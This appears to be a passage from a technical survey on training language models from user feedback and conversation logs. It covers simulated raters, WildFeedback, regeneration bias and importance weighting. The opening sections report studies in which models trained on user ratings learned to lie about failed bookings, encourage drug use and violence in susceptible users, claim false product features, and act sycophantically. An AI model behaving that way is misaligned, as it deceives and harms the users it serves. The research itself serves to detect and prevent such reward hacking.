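Uesato and colleagues warned that a model trained on users' satisfaction may learn to manipulate them, and even a perfectly realistic simulator would not remove this danger. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded. In therapy-style conversations, it learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who would reward this. It did so even when only 2% of users were susceptible, and behaved properly with the rest.

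Using another model to filter out harmful conversations helped in some cases. In the booking task, the assistant stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking instead. Mixing in ordinary safety data had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data.

These experiments don't show that look-ahead makes manipulation worse. The therapy conversations contained a single assistant reply, so immediate ratings were enough to cause the harm. Williams and colleagues also tried looking ahead up to ten steps and found no significant increase in manipulation over one or two steps, which they attribute to unstable training. They expect better long-horizon methods to make manipulation more effective. The users' ratings were also simulated, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the scenarios were unrealistic. They argue that manipulation can emerge even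 if only a small minority of real users rate replies as the simulated users did.

Later studies of real users show milder forms of the same incentive. In *PRISM-X*, people tended to prefer more sycophantic replies, and DPO on their earlier preferences made the model more sycophantic, even though the training didn't look ahead to later turns. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that users gave more thumbs-up than average to conversations that risked weakening their own judgement or control. The ratings covered whole conversations, so they can't show whether users would have preferred a safer reply at a particular turn. Comparing sibling replies could show that, though a user's preference still wouldn't prove that a reply was good for them.

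One answer is to simulate the consequences of a conversation before it is rated. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants that knew each product's features, while the simulated customers had to rely on what the assistants told them. When customers rated the assistants before finding out what they had bought, satisfaction rose during training, but the real value of their purchases fell below zero. The assistants had learned to claim features that the products lacked. When a simulation revealed the outcome before the rating, satisfaction and real value rose together. The simulated outcome depended on the product and not on the assistant's claims, so lying no longer improved the ratings. A study with human participants also favoured this method.

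That works when the outcome exposes the deception. It may not help if the assistant has changed what the user wants, as in the therapy conversations, because the user may still be pleased afterwards. Individual raters are harder to target when the model has no information about them, although it can still learn tricks that work on most people. Flattery has no effect on the hidden tests in ColBench. CollabLLM's comparison with a reference solution offers similar protection, but its reward for engagement doesn't.

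## Learning from logs of real conversations

A company with a deployed assistant can learn from real users instead of simulating them. Its logs contain their reactions, including those of impatient and confused people, whom simulators imitate badly. According to *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI improves ChatGPT by training it further on people's conversations unless they opt out. But most logs are linear transcripts without a score, so a trainer has to infer from the user's next message whether the last reply was good.

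### Turning a follow-up message into a sibling

The simplest way to get a better reply is to ask the user for one. In *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (2019), a chatbot asked users who disliked a reply what it should have said instead. Each answer was in effect a sibling of the disliked reply, an alternative that followed the same history.

In *WildFeedback*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) created sibling replies from existing logs, without interrupting users. They started with 148,715 multi-turn conversations from WildChat, the public collection of ChatGPT logs. GPT-4 checked the messages for nine signs of satisfaction, such as thanks, and nine of dissatisfaction, such as a request for revision. About 12.8% of the conversations contained at least one sign. When a user was dissatisfied, the preceding reply became the rejected one. GPT-4 then summarised what the user wanted and used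 that summary as an instruction to write the preferred reply to the same history. This produced 20,281 preference pairs.

Training on these pairs raised the win rate of Phi 3, a small open model, from 24.3% to 34.9% on AlpacaEval 2, a test of single answers. Pairs chosen by GPT-4 from ordinary instruction data raised it to 32.5%. Llama 3 reached 34.2% with the real feedback and 32.2% with the ordinary data, and Qwen 2 reached 39.4% and 40.6%. Real feedback was thus slightly better for Phi 3 and Llama 3 and slightly worse for Qwen 2. GPT-4 also wrote the preferred replies, while older versions of ChatGPT had written many of the rejected ones, so the models partly learned the difference between a newer and an older model. When each model wrote both replies itself, the lead over the ordinary data was 1.3 to 4.3 points.

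In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested how much the user's follow-up itself contributes. They had Llama-3.1-8B rewrite unsatisfactory replies using the user's next message, then used DPO to train it to prefer the rewrites. The training prompt included a summary of the user's long-term preferences. In a control version, the model answered again without seeing the old reply or the follow-up. OpenAI's o3 then compared the models' replies with ChatGPT's original ones in conversations held out from training.

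| Llama-3.1-8B | Wins against ChatGPT's replies | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.5% | 20.9% |
| Trained on rewrites without the follow-up | 46.3% | 34.7% |
| Trained on rewrites guided by the follow-up | 52.0% | 35.2% |

Most of the improvement came without the user's follow-up correction, which added 5.7 points on real users' conversations and almost nothing on the standard test. Filtering out poor rewrites and prompts with a reward model mattered more. The gain on users' conversations was 23.4 points with filtering and 2.5 without it. In a small study, ten people preferred the trained model to the original Llama in 72.6% of comparisons.

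Jin and colleagues did not want to train on ChatGPT's text, so they replaced the assistant's replies in the logs with replies generated by Llama. As in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a user's complaint may therefore be about a fault that the new reply doesn't have. Jin and colleagues also report that average accuracy on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8%, but the feedback for that experiment came from simulated users who pointed out mistakes that human labellers had already found.

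A rewritten reply can also depend on information that the assistant didn't have. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan. A pair built from this exchange would teach the model to offer vegan recipes to anyone who asks for pasta. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model sort real feedback, it classified only 47.9% as applicable to every user with the same question. A summary of the user's preferences, like the one Jin and colleagues used, reduces the problem for returning users.

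It is also possible to learn from the follow-up without writing a new reply. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, give each token of the original reply the advantage

log π(token | h, follow-up) − log π(token | h),

where each probability also depends on the earlier tokens of the reply. Suppose a user asks for YES or NO, the assistant answers "YES, water is wet", and the user objects. With the objection in its prompt, the model finds the extra words less probable, so training discourages them. An unrelated follow-up hardly changes the probabilities and has little effect.

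Training Qwen3-8B with this method on 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback raised its AlpacaEval 2 score from 49.3% to 51.9%, while training on the same number of random WildChat conversations raised it to 50.7%. On difficult technical prompts, the selected WildFeedback conversations raised the model's score from 14.0 to 15.5, while the random ones lowered it to 13.4. Training the smaller Qwen3-4B simply to imitate the logged replies cut its AlpacaEval 2 score from 37.9% to 18.9%.

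### How reliable the reactions are

Estimates of how often users give feedback vary widely. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) classified 17% of follow-up messages in WildChat as negative, 1% as positive and 82% as neither. Jin and colleagues' figures imply that about 36% of follow-ups were new attempts with feedback. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in 165 of 179 follow-ups, or 92%. Those conversations were longer than average, and feedback becomes more common in later turns. Estimates also depend on what counts as feedback, since a request for more detail can be a complaint or simply the next step.

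Praise is a rare and doubtful signal. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations from a website where people compare models, Liu and colleagues found that prompts followed by praise were lower in quality and slightly more toxic than random prompts. Users often praised a model for complying with a harmful request.

Liu and colleagues then had GPT-4o-mini rewrite WildChat replies that users had complained about, both with and without seeing the user's follow-up, and trained two 7-billion-parameter models to imitate the rewrites. Using the follow-up raised scores on MT-Bench, a set of short questions, from 6.38 to 6.86 for Vicuna and from 5.77 to 6.32 for Mistral. On the longer and harder tasks of WildBench, it lowered scores from 28.0 to 23.4 for Vicuna and from 51.7 to 31.8 for Mistral. One explanation they offer is that WildBench's instructions are already clear, so a model that has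 learned to guess unspoken wishes follows them less closely. The vegan recipe would be an error of this kind.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that the judges are partly at fault. In their test on real feedback, showing a large model the feedback increased how often it fixed the problem the user had raised from 70% to 89%. For a small model, the rate rose from 26% to 53%. Yet when only the version with feedback fixed the problem, a language-model judge preferred that version 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one.

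The judge that decided whether a problem was fixed could see the feedback, so these rates partly measure whether the model did what the user asked. Its verdicts on real feedback also agreed only weakly with a human check (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The evidence is firmer for errors that the researchers had inserted, where agreement was 0.81 and feedback raised the small model's fix rate from 42.7% to 77.9%.

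A few wrong labels can have a large effect. Peng and colleagues trained reward models on 186,000 single replies, each labelled with one of four levels of satisfaction, so they didn't need sibling replies to the same prompt. They corrected 572 labels where a user had complained about a justified refusal. With the corrections, their smaller model recognised a proper refusal as the better reply 90.4% of the time, up from 28.5%. But its accuracy on harmless requests, where answering was right, fell from 97.0% to 72.0%. The corrections seem to have replaced a bias against refusing with a milder bias towards it.

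Users can also be satisfied with a failed attempt because they don't know it failed. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, retrained small models every night on the day's attempts that seemed to have pleased simulated users. In customer-service tasks, the customer saw the conversation but not the company's database. As a result, 80% of the attempts selected for training were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. Across 97 two-week runs on a shopping task, models whose training data contained more failures ended up worse (rank correlation −0.81). Real customers are less polite than simulated ones, so the 80% may be too high, but users' reactions can't supply information that the users lacked, however they are interpreted.

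Jin et al. and Peng et al. both found that, for the same amount of data, feedback from more users produced better models. This is an advantage of logs over small groups of paid raters.

### Branches that users make themselves

Chat products also let users branch a conversation. According to *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), ChatGPT exports each conversation as a tree. Regenerating a reply adds a sibling reply, and editing an earlier message starts a new branch. The researchers had to flatten each tree into a single linear transcript for their analysis.

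Only regenerated replies are true siblings, because they answer the same message. If the user edits the message, the old and new replies answer different messages and can't form a DPO pair. Some regeneration buttons cause the same problem. Dartmouth's *How do I regenerate responses to my prompts?* lists "Add Details" and "More Concise" beside "Try Again", and the first two give the model an instruction it didn't have the first time.

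People regenerate mainly when a reply disappoints them, which biases comparisons between the first reply and the second. Suppose 70% of replies are good, and users regenerate 40% of the bad ones and 5% of the good ones. Then 12% of all first replies are bad and regenerated, and 3.5% are good and regenerated, so 77% of the replies that users regenerate are bad. If the same model writes the second reply, with the same 70% chance of being good, the second reply will be better in 54% of the pairs, worse in 7% and equally good or bad in 39%. A trainer who always labels the second reply as preferred will be right more often than wrong, but will also train on many pairs with no real difference. The data will contain few alternatives to good replies, so they will provide little evidence of how to improve a good reply.

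Users sometimes regenerate a reply for reasons unrelated to its quality. In *Extend*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user describes regenerating replies after server errors and then having to say whether the new reply was better than one that never appeared.

Side-by-side choices avoid some of this selection because the company decides when to offer them. Google occasionally shows AI Studio users two responses and asks which they prefer. The two responses are siblings, judged by someone with a real task. But in *Stupid Feature*, a ChatGPT user complains of having to choose between nearly identical replies, or between two wrong ones. A tie option would keep such choices from being recorded as false preferences.

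The most dissatisfied users may not branch. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) found that messages expressing frustration were among the strongest predictors that people would stop using ChatGPT, so late turns in the logs come disproportionately from people who were willing to continue.

The largest public collections are linear. One version of WildChat contains 4.8 million conversations from April 2023 to July 2025 (*Edit Recommendation*, 2026). Explicit judgements by users are scarcer. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (2026) had only 107 English dialogues in which users had marked the ChatGPT replies that dissatisfied them. Researchers can recover some branches from the text. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) linked each story prompt to the most similar earlier prompt by the same user, which produced 24,291 trees of edits. The trees include prompts that users sent in separate conversations.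 They show what people tried but don't record which story they liked best.

### Estimating how a new model would have done

A log contains no continuation for a reply that the assistant didn't give. A trainer can still estimate how a new model would perform by giving more weight to the conversations it would have been more likely to produce. The probability of a whole transcript is the product of the probabilities of the assistant's replies and the user's messages. The users respond to a given history in the same way whichever model is running, so their part cancels when one divides the new model's probability by the old one's. What remains is the importance weight

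w = product over turns of π_new(a|h) / π_old(a|h).

Multiplying each logged score by its weight and averaging gives an unbiased estimate of the new model's expected score, but only if the logs cover the new model's replies. Weighting can't account for replies that never appear in the logs.

If the new model is 1.2 times as likely as the old one to give each logged reply, a ten-turn conversation has a weight of 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2. Its score, including any effect of luck, then counts about six times as much as the score of a conversation with a weight of 1. Other conversations must count for less, because the weights average 1. Suppose that at each turn, half of the old model's replies are 1.2 times as likely under the new model and the other half are 0.8 times as likely. On average, only one conversation in 1,024 has a weight of 6.2, while a conversation with five replies of each kind has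 a weight of 0.82.

The variance of the weights after T turns is

Var(w) = (1 + v)^T − 1,

where v is the variance of the ratio at one turn, here 0.04. After ten turns the variance is 0.48. If scores are unrelated to weights, n logged conversations are then worth roughly n/(1 + v)^T conversations with the new model.

| Ratios at each turn, equally likely | Value of 1,000 logs, 5 turns | 10 turns | 20 turns |
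|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 or 0.8 | 822 | 676 | 456 |
| 1.5 or 0.5 | 328 | 107 | 12 |

Small differences between models are therefore manageable over ten turns, but larger ones soon make most of the logs useless. Even a ratio of 1.2 per reply is optimistic for language models, because a 200-token reply has a ratio of 7.3 if each token is just 1% more likely under the new model.

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, reduce the variance by weighting states instead of whole sequences of actions. This doesn't help in dialogue, where different conversations never lead to the same history. More basically, public logs don't include the old model's probabilities, which are needed to compute the weights, as Kleine Buening and colleagues point out for WildChat. Their method omits the weights, which introduces some bias.

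Another approach is to learn Q(h,a) from the logs and choose replies with high estimates. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues tried this in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), using 14,232 pairs of user messages and chatbot replies. They rewarded signs of a good conversation, such as positive sentiment, laughter and longer messages from the user, as well as questions from the chatbot.

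The reply with the highest estimated value is often one whose value has been overestimated. If 100 possible replies all have a true value of 0.5, and the estimates have a standard error of 0.1, the highest estimate will be about 0.75. Trying that reply on users would correct the estimate, but a model that learns only from logs can't do this. In the experiment, ordinary Q-learning produced long, barely coherent replies with a question in every turn.

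Jaques and colleagues limited the problem by penalizing models for drifting from a pretrained model, much as RLHF does. People who chatted with the resulting models gave them an average total of up to 14.7 on five seven-point scales, compared with 11.9 for ordinary Q-learning. Rewarding the sentiment of users' messages worked better than rewarding their explicit votes (15.4 against 13.0), because few people voted. Users reacted more positively to the new models than to the pretrained model, but did not rate their quality higher.
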